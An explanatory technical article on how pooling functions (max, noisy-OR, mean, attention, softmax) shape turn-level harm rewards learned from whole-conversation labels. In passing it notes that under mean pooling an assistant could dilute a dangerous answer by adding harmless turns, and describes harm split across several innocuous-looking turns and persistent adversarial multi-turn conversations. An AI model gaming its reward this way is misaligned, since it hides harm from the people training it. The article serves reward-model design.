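# How pooling functions shape turn rewards learned from whole-conversation labels

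## Conversation labels, turn scores and the function that joins them

A pooling function combines several scores into one. In the training of AI assistants, it can combine scores for the separate turns of a conversation into one score for the whole conversation. This is useful when people have judged only whole conversations but training requires a judgement of every turn. Developers build a model that scores each turn, pool the scores, and adjust the model until the pooled score agrees with the label people gave the conversation. The resulting turn scores depend on the pooling function as well as on the conversations and their labels.

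A reward model takes in text, such as a prompt and a reply, and outputs a number, the reward, for how good or bad the text is. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the policy, which writes the replies, so that replies with a high reward become more likely. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a widely used reward model design in which a language model processes the prompt and the reply. A linear layer then turns the model's internal representation at the last token (a word or a piece of one) into r(x, y), the reward for reply y to prompt x.

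Reward models usually learn from pairs. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to their pick. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, this probability is σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the reply they preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a higher reward to mean that [the same raters would be more likely to prefer the reply](#). The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the reward of a single reply cannot be interpreted as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

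In another kind of data, each conversation has its own label. Suppose a person marks each conversation as bad (1) or not bad (0), and the reward model predicts the probability P of a bad mark. As in medical testing, "positive" refers to the label researchers are looking for, so here it means bad (harmful, wrong or failed). The turn scores also lie between 0 and 1, but training compares only P with a label. Whether a turn score can be read as a probability depends on the pooling function that combines the scores into P.

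### One label for many turns

The plainest reason to label whole conversations is that it takes far fewer judgements than labelling every turn. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which averaged about 31 minutes. Afterwards, as part of a survey, the participants reported how positive or negative they had felt during the conversation. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), which draws on the same recordings, reports an average of 159 turns per conversation, so labelling every turn would take some 264,000 judgements.

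Labeling whole conversations also has an advantage, because some turns have effects that show only later. A clarifying question may look like a delay when the assistant asks it but save the user an hour by the end. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) justifies having people compare entire conversations on the grounds that a rater who judges turn by turn can miss such effects.

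Reinforcement learning can run on the conversation's label alone, but then every turn of a bad conversation is penalized, including the ones that did no harm. Deciding which turns are responsible for the label is called credit assignment. In work on emotional dialogue, *MICA* (2026) states that methods that reduce a dialogue to one reward assign credit to turns only weakly, and *EIBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of a single score at the end. Credit assignment gets harder as interactions get longer, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes for agents that use tools and write code.

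Rewards for single turns seem to help. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), they consistently outperformed a reward on the outcome alone under three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The method estimates a reward for each token and then adds these up within each turn, so the result is evidence for turn rewards in general but not for any particular pooling function.

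Lee and colleagues derived turn rewards from their survey ratings by requiring the rewards in a conversation to add up to its rating, so their pooling function is the sum. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* kept the sum but imposed it through a prompt, which gave a language model the transcript and the rating and told it to divide the rating among one speaker's utterances so that the shares added up to the total.

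### Learning from labelled bags

This problem is a case of multiple-instance learning (MIL), which means learning from labels on groups of items when the items have none of their own. Each group is called a bag and each item an instance. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) posed the problem for drug design, where a molecule can take many shapes and a measurement shows whether it binds to its target, but not which shape binds. The molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances.

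Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied multiple instance learning to reward models for simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. Their bag is a whole run of behaviour with one overall score, and each step is an instance. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, did the same for mathematical reasoning, with the correctness of the final answer as the label. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step of reasoning, whereas an outcome reward model judges only the final answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. For dialogue, the bag is a conversation and the instances are the assistant's turns. Few experiments test pooling directly on dialogue, and much of the evidence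 comes from these other fields and from the detection of sounds in recordings.

Take a conversation with five assistant turns, in which the third gives dangerous advice about the dose of a medicine and the rest are harmless. The reward model gives each turn t a score p_t, its estimate that the turn is bad: 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. The pooling function combines the five into P. Training then compares P with the conversation's label Y through the bag loss, usually the cross-entropy

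L = −Y log P − (1 − Y) log(1 − P),

which is small when P is close to the label and grows without limit as P approaches the wrong end of the scale. No label for a turn appears anywhere in it.

The turn scores nevertheless change, because the gradient of the loss passes back through the pooling function. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, who trained networks to locate sounds in recordings with one set of labels per recording, split this gradient with the chain rule:

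∂L/∂p_t = ∂L/∂P × ∂P/∂p_t, where ∂L/∂P = −Y/P + (1 − Y)/(1 − P).

The factor ∂L/∂P is the same for every turn in the conversation. If the label is bad, it is negative and training pushes P up. Otherwise, it is positive and training pushes P down. The factor ∂P/∂p_t measures how much P changes when one turn score changes. It comes from the pooling function and determines each turn's share of the push. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, call each instance's share its responsibility for the prediction.

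The gradient passes from each turn score into the network's weights, which are shared across every turn of every conversation. MIL needs this sharing to distinguish between turns. A greeting occurs in good and bad conversations alike, so the updates to its score largely cancel, while advice to double a dose occurs mostly in bad ones, so its score rises. The method separates turns imperfectly because many sets of turn scores can fit the same conversation labels, as Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) illustrate in *Multiple Instance Learning*.

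### A turn alone or a prefix

The reward model can take as input either a single turn or the prefix, which is the conversation from its start through that turn. Many turns make little sense alone. For example, "Yes, twice a day is fine" is good or dangerous depending on the question. Early and colleagues built a control task with this property, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a treasure only if it has already fetched a key. A model that scores each step from the agent's current position alone lacks information about whether the agent has the key, but their models keep a memory of earlier steps. The dialogue reward model of Lee and colleagues also takes the earlier conversation as input, along with the new utterance.

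A score for a prefix can answer either of two questions, though. One is whether the latest turn is bad, given what came before. The other is whether anything has gone wrong so far. Jia and colleagues chose the second for mathematics, because steps that follow an error inherit it and nobody can say cleanly whether they are correct; *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for marking only the first wrong step. Under this definition the true labels can never return from bad to good, since a longer prefix still contains the old error. The five scores above fall from 0.70 to 0.10 after the third turn, so they answer the first question. A perfect model for the second would stay high to the end. (Some researchers use "process reward model" for something else again, an estimate of whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer.)

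Prefixes also include the order of events, which classical MIL leaves out. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) defines a bag as a collection of instances that have no order and do not depend on one another. Shuffling the five turn scores doesn't change their maximum or mean, so if order matters to the label, the reward model has to capture it before pooling.

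The last prefix is the entire conversation, so a network can predict the label from that instance alone and learn almost nothing about the earlier ones. This problem matters most for max and attention pooling.

### Pooling scores or pooling embeddings

Before the network has a score for a turn it has an embedding, a list of numbers h_t that represents the turn's content. A final layer g converts the embedding into the score, p_t = g(h_t). Pooling can come after this layer or before it:

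- pooling scores: P = Pool(g(h_1), …, g(h_T))
- pooling embeddings: P = g(Pool(h_1, …, h_T))

Ilse and colleagues call these the instance-level and embedding-level approaches. They cite earlier work that favours embeddings for predicting the bag's label because a poorly trained instance classifier adds errors. But a model that pools embeddings doesn't have to produce turn scores. Applying g to a single h_t still gives a number, but McFee and colleagues point out that this number has no direct relationship to the prediction for the bag, because g is usually non-linear.

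If each embedding is the log-odds of the turn's score, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), and g converts log-odds back into a probability, then averaging the five embeddings in the example and applying g gives 0.13. Averaging the five scores directly gives 0.20.

Early and colleagues tried to recover step rewards from a model that pools embeddings by taking the difference between its predictions after successive steps. The recovered rewards were often poor on their control tasks. They suggest this is probably because the model never computes step rewards during training and no gradient passes through them. This is a good reason to pool scores instead of embeddings when the goal is to learn turn rewards, and the rules compared below do so.

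### One conversation, four predictions

The table shows four pooling functions applied to the same five scores. A real model would learn its attention weights, but in this example they are fixed at 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60, so the last turn gets most of the weight.

| Pooling function | Calculation | P | Bag loss, label bad | Bag loss, label not bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | largest of the five scores | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
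| Noisy-OR | 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.95) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.52 |
| Mean | (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.05) ÷ 5 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Attention | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.67 | 0.21 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, max and noisy-OR pooling classify the conversation as bad, while mean and attention pooling classify it as fine. If the user labelled it bad, the prediction under max pooling is already roughly right, and ∂L/∂P is about −1.4. Under mean pooling, the same turn scores give a seriously wrong prediction, and ∂L/∂P is −5, three and a half times the magnitude. The derivative ∂P/∂p_t determines how much of that gradient reaches the dangerous third turn and how much reaches the four harmless ones.

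## The assumption that one bad turn makes a conversation bad, and how well it fits harm

Max and noisy-OR pooling both rest on the standard multiple-instance assumption, under which a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. For conversations, this means one bad turn makes the conversation bad, and no conversation is bad without one. Most harm labels come close to fitting this assumption. Developers can make some of the others fit by letting the reward model read each turn together with the conversation before it.

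Let y_t be the true label of turn t, which is 1 if the turn is bad and 0 if not. Raters never record it. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, write the assumption as a logical "or" of these hidden labels:

Y = y_1 ∨ y_2 ∨ … ∨ y_T

The "or" of several zeros and ones is simply the largest of them, so Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *Multiple Instance Learning with Trainable Decision Tree Ensembles*, write the same rule as a maximum, Y = max(y_1, …, y_T), and train on that. Subtracting both sides from 1 turns the rule into a product:

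1 − Y = (1 − y_1) × (1 − y_2) × … × (1 − y_T)

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a conversation is good if and only if every turn in it is good. This is equivalent to assuming that one bad turn makes a conversation bad.

Foulds and Frank warn that swapping the two labels changes what the assumption means. Suppose a dataset codes good conversations as 1 and a developer still takes the maximum. One good turn then makes a conversation good, so a conversation that opens with a polite greeting counts as good even if a later turn advises doubling a dose. With that coding, the right rule is the minimum, which makes a conversation bad if any turn is bad.

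### What good and bad labels reveal about turns

The true labels of five turns can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns. Under the assumption, a good conversation has only one possible pattern, with all five turns good, while a bad conversation could have any of the other 31. A rater who marks a conversation as good has therefore in effect labelled every turn, but one who marks it as bad has established only that at least one turn is bad.

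Foulds and Frank cite a 2007 result by Zhou and Xu that learning from bags under the standard assumption is a kind of semi-supervised learning, in which some examples have labels and others have none. The turns of good conversations are all labelled good. The turns of bad conversations have no labels, but each bad conversation must contain at least one bad turn. A turn is certain to be bad only if it is the sole assistant turn in a bad conversation, so a short bad conversation provides more information about its turns than a long one.

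When a conversation is labelled bad, how much remains unknown about its turns depends on how many of them are bad. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined failed dialogues and failed AI agent runs in five datasets. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Turns with an average rating of at least 4 made up 4.7% of turns in customer-support chats and 11.3% in tasks where agents use software tools, with the other datasets in between. The first such turn came late, on average between 59% and 84% of the way through. The failures were unresolved requests and unfinished tasks, not harm, and a turn can be relevant to a failure without being bad. But if harmful turns are about as rare, roughly nine in ten turns of a harmful conversation are harmless.

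In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) compared copying a conversation's label to every turn with labeling turns individually. They studied online grooming, in which an adult gradually gains a child's trust in order to exploit the child. The conversations were between people, with no AI assistant involved. They trained a model on each kind of label and measured how well it raised an alert as a conversation unfolded. Their measure, latency-F1, combines missed cases and false alarms into one score and reduces it when alerts come late. The model trained on turn labels scored 0.211, and the one trained on copied labels scored 0.002. Both had a recall of 1.000, so the gap came from false alarms. With turn labels, 20.2% of alerts were correct, compared with 0.1% with copied labels.

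The training data helps explain this poor result. The 77 grooming conversations averaged 1,430 turns, while the 519 normal ones averaged 121. Copying each conversation's label to its turns therefore marks about 110,000 turns as risky and only 63,000 as safe, and the risky ones include all the greetings and small talk in the grooming conversations. The experiment is strong evidence against copying labels, but it is not evidence for any pooling function, because An and colleagues did not train one.

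The asymmetry also affects how developers should read accuracy figures. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a classifier that mislabels 1% of the instances in every negative bag. It is 99% accurate on those instances but 0% accurate on the bags, because one false positive makes the whole bag positive. In a bad conversation, which is a positive bag, a reward model that has found one bad turn can miss the others, or give harmless turns high scores, and still predict the conversation's label correctly. Excellent accuracy on bad conversations therefore doesn't show that the model scores their turns well.

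### Weaker assumptions

Foulds and Frank explain the main alternatives with a puzzle about a jailer. Each keychain is a bag, each key is an instance, and a keychain is positive if it opens a certain door. Under the standard assumption, one working key is enough. The puzzle then gets harder:

- **Presence.** The door has several kinds of lock, and the keychain needs a key for each. A conversation is bad only if it contains every one of several kinds of turn.
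- **Threshold.** There are several copies of a lock and each key works only once, so opening the door takes a set number of keys. With a single kind of bad turn, the conversation is bad if y_1 + … + y_T ≥ θ.
- **Count.** The jailer also turns away anyone with too many keys, so the number has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

Each of these includes the previous one as a special case, and presence with a single kind of lock is the same as the standard assumption.

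The collective assumption works differently. Every instance contributes equally, and the probability that the bag is positive is the average of the instances' probabilities:

P(Y = 1) = (1/T) × [P(y_1 = 1) + … + P(y_T = 1)]

This is mean pooling. Foulds and Frank also describe a weighted version in which some instances count for more. The plain average cannot reproduce the standard assumption, but the weighted average comes very close if positive instances have large weights and all others have weights near zero. Carbonneau and colleagues use "collective" more loosely, for any rule in which more than one instance determines the label. Their example is a traffic jam, which takes many cars.

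Weaker assumptions fit more kinds of label but provide less information. For a five-turn conversation, the table shows how many of the 32 patterns of good and bad turns remain possible after each label.

| Assumption | Label if one turn in five is bad | Patterns left by a good label | Patterns left by a bad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Bad | 1 | 31 |
| Threshold of two | Good | 6 | 26 |
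| Collective | Bad with probability 0.2 | 31 | 31 |

With a threshold of two, a good conversation may contain one bad turn, so its turns are no longer reliable examples of good turns. Under the collective assumption, a good label rules out only that all five turns are bad. The standard assumption, that one bad turn makes a conversation bad, is worth keeping wherever it is true, because it is the only one of the three that lets us label every turn in a good conversation as good.

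High accuracy on conversations is weak evidence that the assumption is true. Researchers adopted it for the original drug data, where it seemed to follow from the chemistry, but Foulds and Frank report that methods that do not conform to it have also done very well on those data.

### Why most harm labels fit

The assumption's fit depends on the question raters answer. Suppose they are told to mark a conversation as bad if the assistant ever gives dangerous medical advice. The word "ever" makes this prohibition a logical "or" over turns, so one turn with such advice is enough to make the conversation bad.

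Computer scientists call a requirement of this form a safety property. The term covers any prohibition on a program's behaviour, whether or not anyone could get hurt. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) formally defines safety properties as those for which every violation has a bad prefix, an opening stretch of the program's behaviour after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The lecture slides *Defining Liveness* describe a safety property as an unconditional prohibition, and add that if the bad thing occurs, one can recognize it at an identifiable point. Liveness properties instead require that something good eventually happens, so an unfinished run can always still satisfy them. Helpfulness is often closer to this type.

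Researchers who measure harm in chat logs often count a conversation as harmful if it contains a single harmful turn, just as a single violation breaks a prohibition. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbot platforms, reports that 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations contained toxic replies from the chatbot, depending on the detector. One toxic reply puts a conversation in this group regardless of how many harmless replies it contains, so the standard assumption holds here by definition.

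Good turns also cannot make up for a prohibited one. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in its third turn, fifteen more turns of sound advice about sleep and diet do not make the conversation safe, because the user may already have taken the medicine. If those fifteen turns each score 0.05 and follow the five in the running example, the maximum stays at 0.70, while the mean falls from 0.20 to 0.09. Under mean pooling, an assistant could therefore lower the conversation's score by adding harmless turns after a dangerous answer.

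When a rule prohibits something, a single violation makes a conversation bad whatever its length, but longer conversations are more likely to contain one. If every turn independently has a 1% chance of being bad, about 5% of five-turn conversations and 63% of hundred-turn conversations will be bad. This is consistent with the assumption, since a longer conversation offers more opportunities for harm.

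The chance that any given turn is harmful can also rise as a conversation continues. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one language model play a persistent adversarial user against three others, starting from two harmful prompts, while a classifier judged every reply. Depending on the model and prompt, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% at depth 11 and 15% to 44% at depth 101. Ordinary users are much less persistent, so these rates do not carry over to everyday use. But if a training set contains many such conversations, length alone predicts the label, and a reward model that reads prefixes could learn to give late turns high scores just because they are late. Comparing good and bad conversations of similar length would reveal this.

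### Harm that no single turn contains

Suppose a user asks five questions, each of which the assistant could safely answer on its own, but the five answers together help with something dangerous. If the instances are single turns, every y_t is 0 and Y is 1, which the standard assumption rules out. Training will still raise the score of at least one harmless answer. The same answer also occurs in good conversations, where training lowers its score, so the model can't fit both. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, measures success as a breach in a single turn and does not model how risk compounds over several turns.

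One remedy is the presence assumption, under which the conversation is bad if it contains all five pieces. The reward model would then need a separate score for each kind of piece, and someone would have to specify the kinds or find a way to learn them. A simpler remedy is to treat each prefix of the conversation as an instance. The standard assumption then holds again, because the prefix that ends with the fifth answer contains all the pieces and is bad, while the four shorter ones are good.

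Prefixes also repair the case of a turn that is harmful only in context, such as "Yes, twice a day is fine".

The repair puts all the blame for the five answers on the last one, although each contributed equally. This may be acceptable for training an assistant, because the fifth answer was its last chance to refuse. It would be less acceptable if a careful assistant should have noticed the pattern by the third question. In that case the third prefix is already bad by the developer's standard, and the instructions to raters should describe that standard.

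Using prefixes also makes half of the assumption true by definition. The last prefix is the entire conversation, so a bad conversation always has at least one bad prefix. A developer only has to assume the other half, that a good conversation has no bad prefix. This means that once a conversation has gone bad, nothing that follows can make it good, which is the condition in Tripakis's definition of a safety property.

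*ParetoMIL* (2025), a method for detecting risk early in a dialogue, builds this condition into the pooling function. It learns from labels on whole dialogues, scores each turn in the context of the dialogue so far, and combines the scores with monotone pooling, so the estimated risk never falls as the dialogue proceeds. A running maximum, the simplest rule with this property, would turn the five scores of the running example into 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. A second component, trained with reinforcement learning, decides when to raise an alert, and a single setting controls how much accuracy to give up for an earlier warning. On multi-turn dialogues, the method balanced accuracy and early warning better than strong baselines. Monotone risk suits a prohibition well, since a dangerous answer still counts as a violation whatever follows it. However, if an early turn triggers a false alarm,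 later evidence cannot lower the estimate.

*Live or Lie* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the bag label but changes the instances in a different way. It studies fraud in live-streaming rooms on Douyin, a Chinese video platform, where each room has one label, risky or not. In a typical scheme, the streamer promotes an offer, and planted viewers post enthusiastic comments and send virtual gifts to make it look genuine. Each action looks harmless on its own, and the evidence is in their timing and coordination. The paper therefore groups each user's actions within a 100-second slot into one instance. Its network, AC-MIL, uses the first 30 minutes of activity in a room. It relates the actions to one another, then relates the instances to one another, and then predicts the room's label.

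They compared methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and would be about 0.09 for random guessing on these data. On the larger of two datasets, AC-MIL scored 0.768 and mi-NET, which pools predictions for separate instances directly, scored 0.728. On the smaller one, the scores were 0.731 and 0.691. The difference is 0.04 on both datasets, but the two networks differ in many respects besides their use of context. In a narrower comparison, removing the component of AC-MIL that relates each action to all the others lowered its score on the smaller dataset from 0.731 to 0.715, so context helped modestly in this setting.

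The results cover predictions for rooms, not for instances. AC-MIL uses attention weights to point moderators to suspicious moments, but Qiao and colleagues illustrate these weights with case studies instead of testing them against labels. The network also reads the full half-hour at once, so its representation of an early action can reflect what happened later. A prefix ends at its own turn, so it is the better choice for rewarding an assistant that could not have known what came next.

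Grooming combines several of these difficulties. An and colleagues follow a theory that divides it into stages. The adult first exchanges personal information in what looks like friendly conversation, then escalates the manipulation over the next two stages. The researchers label turns in these later stages as risky, and label the early exchanges and every turn of a normal conversation as safe. These labels satisfy the standard assumption as long as each grooming conversation reaches a later stage. But this means treating the early turns as harmless, although in hindsight they were part of the manipulation.

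Prefixes solve only part of this problem. They help with later turns that are sinister because of what led up to them, but not with the opening. The first fifty turns of a grooming conversation and of a genuine friendship may read alike, and no model that sees only those turns can separate them reliably. Training on a "grooming" label for the whole conversation still pushes the model to try. The earlier detection systems in An and colleagues' comparison learned from conversation labels alone, and the best of them raised nearly half its alerts on turns that belonged to no stage of grooming and another 29% during the exchange of personal information. The new system, which used turn labels and reinforcement learning, raised 71% of its alerts on turns from the first of the two escalating stages.

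Those earlier systems also put a threshold assumption into practice. They classified overlapping windows of 50 messages and raised an alert once the number of positive windows among the last ten passed a threshold, which An and colleagues set to five. This prevents a single misclassified window from triggering an alert, but it delays correct alerts. The best of these systems still had a latency-F1 of only 0.062, compared with 0.365 for the new system.

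### Retractions

Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in its third turn, and in its fourth says the dose was wrong, gives the right one and tells the user not to take the medicine yet. If raters are asked whether the assistant ever gave dangerous advice, the standard assumption holds, because the third turn alone makes the conversation bad. It fails if they are asked whether the conversation left the user in danger, since many would call this conversation good.

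The assumption still fails when applied to prefixes. Under the second question, the prefix that ends at the third turn is bad and the one that ends at the fourth is good, so a good conversation has a bad prefix, which the assumption forbids. Max pooling over accurate prefix scores would label the conversation bad, as would any monotone risk, including *ParetoMIL*'s. If the developer trains on the good label anyway, the reward model learns to give dangerous advice a low risk score when a correction usually follows, even though it scores the advice before the correction exists.

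The count assumption can represent a retraction if the developer treats it as a second kind of turn with an upper limit of zero, so that a conversation is bad if it contains at least one harmful turn and no retraction. But counts ignore order, so correcting an unrelated slip in the first turn would offset dangerous advice in the third, unless the model matched each correction to the statement it corrects.

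Changing the instructions to raters is easier than changing the pooling function. Raters can say whether harm ever occurred and, separately, whether the assistant corrected it. The first label then satisfies the assumption that one bad turn makes a conversation bad, and the second can be used to reward the correction without removing the penalty for the mistake. If a correction cancelled the penalty entirely, training would not discourage the mistake.

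### Bad turns that raters miss

The standard assumption is most informative when a conversation is labeled good, but a mistaken label also does the most damage there. If raters notice any given bad turn 80% of the time, a fifth of the conversations with exactly one bad turn receive a good label. Training then treats that bad turn as certainly good. In the running example, the third turn has a score of 0.70, and under max pooling a mistaken good label applies the entire correction to that turn, penalizing the model for correctly giving it a high score.

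Raters are more likely to miss a harmful turn in a longer conversation, since they may tire and skim, and more likely still when the harm is subtle. Their error rate is hard to measure without a reliable answer key, but disagreement between automatic detectors gives some idea of the problem. *WildChat* (2024), a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, ran two toxicity detectors on every turn. One flagged 8.12% of user turns and the other 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. They agreed on just over a third of the turns that at least one flagged. The rest include both false alarms and misses, which the comparison cannot separate.

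Automatic detectors, unlike tired raters, tend to mark too many long conversations as bad. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will mark 63% of harmless hundred-turn conversations as bad. Requiring two flagged turns would cut this to about 26%, but it would also miss conversations with only one harmful turn, even though a prohibition covers those too.

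Prefixes do not help with either kind of error, because the label is wrong, not the instances. Having a second rater read the conversation does help. Two raters who each catch 80% of bad turns would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent. In practice they will probably overlook some of the same subtle turns, so the improvement will be smaller.

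## Max pooling and its softened forms

Max pooling takes the highest turn score as the prediction for the whole conversation:

P = max(p_1, …, p_T)

Max pooling applies the standard multiple-instance assumption to the scores. If the same cut-off applies to turns and conversations, the model classifies a conversation as bad exactly when it classifies at least one of its turns as bad. In training, however, the gradient from each label reaches only the highest-scoring turn, so a network can learn to classify conversations well while scoring most of their turns inaccurately. Softened forms of max pooling spread the gradient over more turns.

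The derivative of P is very simple:

∂P/∂p_t = 1 if p_t is the highest score, and 0 otherwise

If two turns tie for the highest score, P has no derivative. McFee and colleagues explain that training can then use any weighted average of the tied turns' gradients, and that most software picks one turn at random.

### One label changes one score

In the running example, the third turn has the highest score, 0.70. If the user labelled the conversation bad, the third turn receives the whole gradient of about −1.4 and its score rises, while the four harmless turns receive no gradient. If the user labelled the conversation good, the gradient is 1/(1 − 0.70), or about 3.3, and the third turn's score falls. Both updates make sense under the standard assumption, because the highest-scoring turn is the one the model scores as most likely to be bad in a bad conversation, and its score is the largest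 error in a good one.

When a conversation is labeled good, all five scores should fall, but the first pass through the data lowers only the third. Once that score drops below 0.10, the second or fourth turn has the highest score, and training lowers that score instead. The loss reaches zero only when every score is zero, so the model eventually learns from every turn. When a conversation is labeled bad, the loss reaches zero as soon as one score reaches 1, whatever the other four are.

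### Missed turns, early guesses and false alarms

Suppose the fifth turn of the example is also dangerous and has a score of 0.60. A bad label raises the third turn's score but not the fifth's. Because the turns share the network's weights, the model can still learn about the fifth turn from other conversations in which a similar turn has the highest score. But some kinds of bad turn rarely occur without a worse one. An assistant might recommend a dangerous dose and then reassure the user there is no need to see a doctor. If the recommendation always scores higher, no label directly raises the score of the reassurance.

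Wang and colleagues found this bias in sound detection. With max pooling, their network detected 27.7% of the one-second segments that contained a target sound, compared with 42.0% with linear softmax, one of the softened rules. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, was similar, at 49.0% with max pooling and 45.6% with linear softmax.

Max pooling can also reinforce an early mistake. Scores are close to random at the start of training, so a harmless second turn might score 0.51 and the dangerous third turn 0.50. Labeling the conversation bad then raises the second turn's score, which increases its lead on the next pass. For this reason, McFee and colleagues describe max pooling as unstable and sensitive to the network's random starting weights.

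Training on good conversations usually corrects such mistakes, because it lowers the scores of similar harmless turns there. The correction fails for harmless turns that occur mostly in bad conversations. Suppose an assistant often refuses a follow-up request after giving harmful help. If the network happens to score refusals high at first, bad labels keep raising those scores, and good conversations may contain too few refusals to bring them down.

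A theoretical result suggests that random mistakes matter less when there is plenty of data. *EM-Based Iterations for Multiple Instance Learning on a Query-Value Model* (Levien, 2026) analyses a method that repeatedly guesses which instance determined each bag's label and refits the model as if the guesses were right. When the instances follow a Gaussian distribution, even a random first guess gives a model that points in the right direction on average. With enough bags, a single round is likely to recover how the chosen instance determines the label. The number of bags needed grows slightly faster than the square of the number of instances per bag. The wrong guesses cancel out in this setting because they are random. Mistakes about refusals would all bias the model in the same direction, so more data of the same kind would not remove them.

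Finally, max pooling lets a single false alarm determine the prediction. If the model misreads one harmless turn and scores it 0.90, P is at least 0.90 even if every other turn scores near zero. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for microscope slides, where a bag can contain tens of thousands of image tiles. The method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much each tile's score varies. It divides each score by this variation and uses the tile with the highest result, so a tile with a high but unstable score is less likely to be chosen. In tests on bags of 100 handwritten digits, where a positive bag contained exactly one 9, the method outperformed max, mean and attention pooling in most cases, especially with small training sets, although attention pooling caught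 up at 350 to 500 bags.

### The collapse onto the last prefix

When the instances are prefixes, max pooling can fail completely. Jia and colleagues first tried it on mathematical reasoning with a seven-billion-parameter language model, intending to train a process reward model, but they got an outcome reward model. After training, the model's scores, averaged over 1,024 wrong solutions, stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. The model's ability to locate the first error improved early in training and then collapsed.

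The loss does not penalize this behaviour. Suppose a conversation has five prefixes and the assistant goes wrong in the third turn. The correct scores are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, but scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 have the same maximum and therefore the same loss of zero. The second set is also easier to learn, because the last prefix contains everything that could have led to the label. Once the last prefix has the highest score in most bad conversations, the earlier prefixes in those conversations receive no gradient.

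The same risk applies to a dialogue reward model that reads the history, because its last instance is also the whole conversation. The incentive to rely on late turns may be even stronger than in mathematics, because users react to what the assistant tells them. If a user writes that the advice made them ill, every later prefix contains that message, and it may predict the label better than the advice itself does.

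Scoring each turn without its history avoids the problem, but the model then cannot judge turns that are harmful only in context. Developers can check for a collapse by averaging the scores at each relative position in bad conversations, as Jia and colleagues did. Baidya and colleagues examined failed dialogues and agent runs and found that the first turn relevant to the failure usually came well before the end, so if scores in similar data rise only at the last turn, the model has probably collapsed.

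### Rules between the maximum and the mean

The softened rules predict a weighted average of the turn scores and give higher scores more weight. They differ in how quickly the weight grows with the score:

- **Linear softmax** makes each turn's weight proportional to its score, so P = (p_1² + … + p_T²) / (p_1 + … + p_T).
- **Exponential softmax** makes the weight proportional to e^(p_t).
- **Softmax-weighted sum** makes the weight proportional to e^(p_t/α), where α is a positive number called the temperature.

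Written out in full, the softmax-weighted sum is

P = w_1 p_1 + … + w_T p_T, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p_1/α) + … + e^(p_T/α))

Exponential softmax is the special case α = 1. As α approaches zero the rule approaches max pooling, and as α grows it approaches the mean. (McFee and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse, so a high value in their paper means a rule close to the maximum.)

With α = 0.2, the weights in the running example are proportional to e^3.5 = 33.1 for the third turn, e^0.5 = 1.65 for the second and fourth, and e^0.25 = 1.28 for the first and last. The third turn therefore gets 85% of the weight, and P is 0.61. The table compares the rules on the same five scores. Its last three columns show how much P changes per unit change in one score.

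| Pooling function | P | Third turn (0.70) | A turn at 0.10 | A turn at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.25 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Linear softmax | 0.52 | 0.89 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Exponential softmax | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The negative numbers arise because a low score pulls the average down, and raising it a little also gives it more weight. For linear softmax, Wang and colleagues derive

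∂P/∂p_t = (2p_t − P) / (p_1 + … + p_T)

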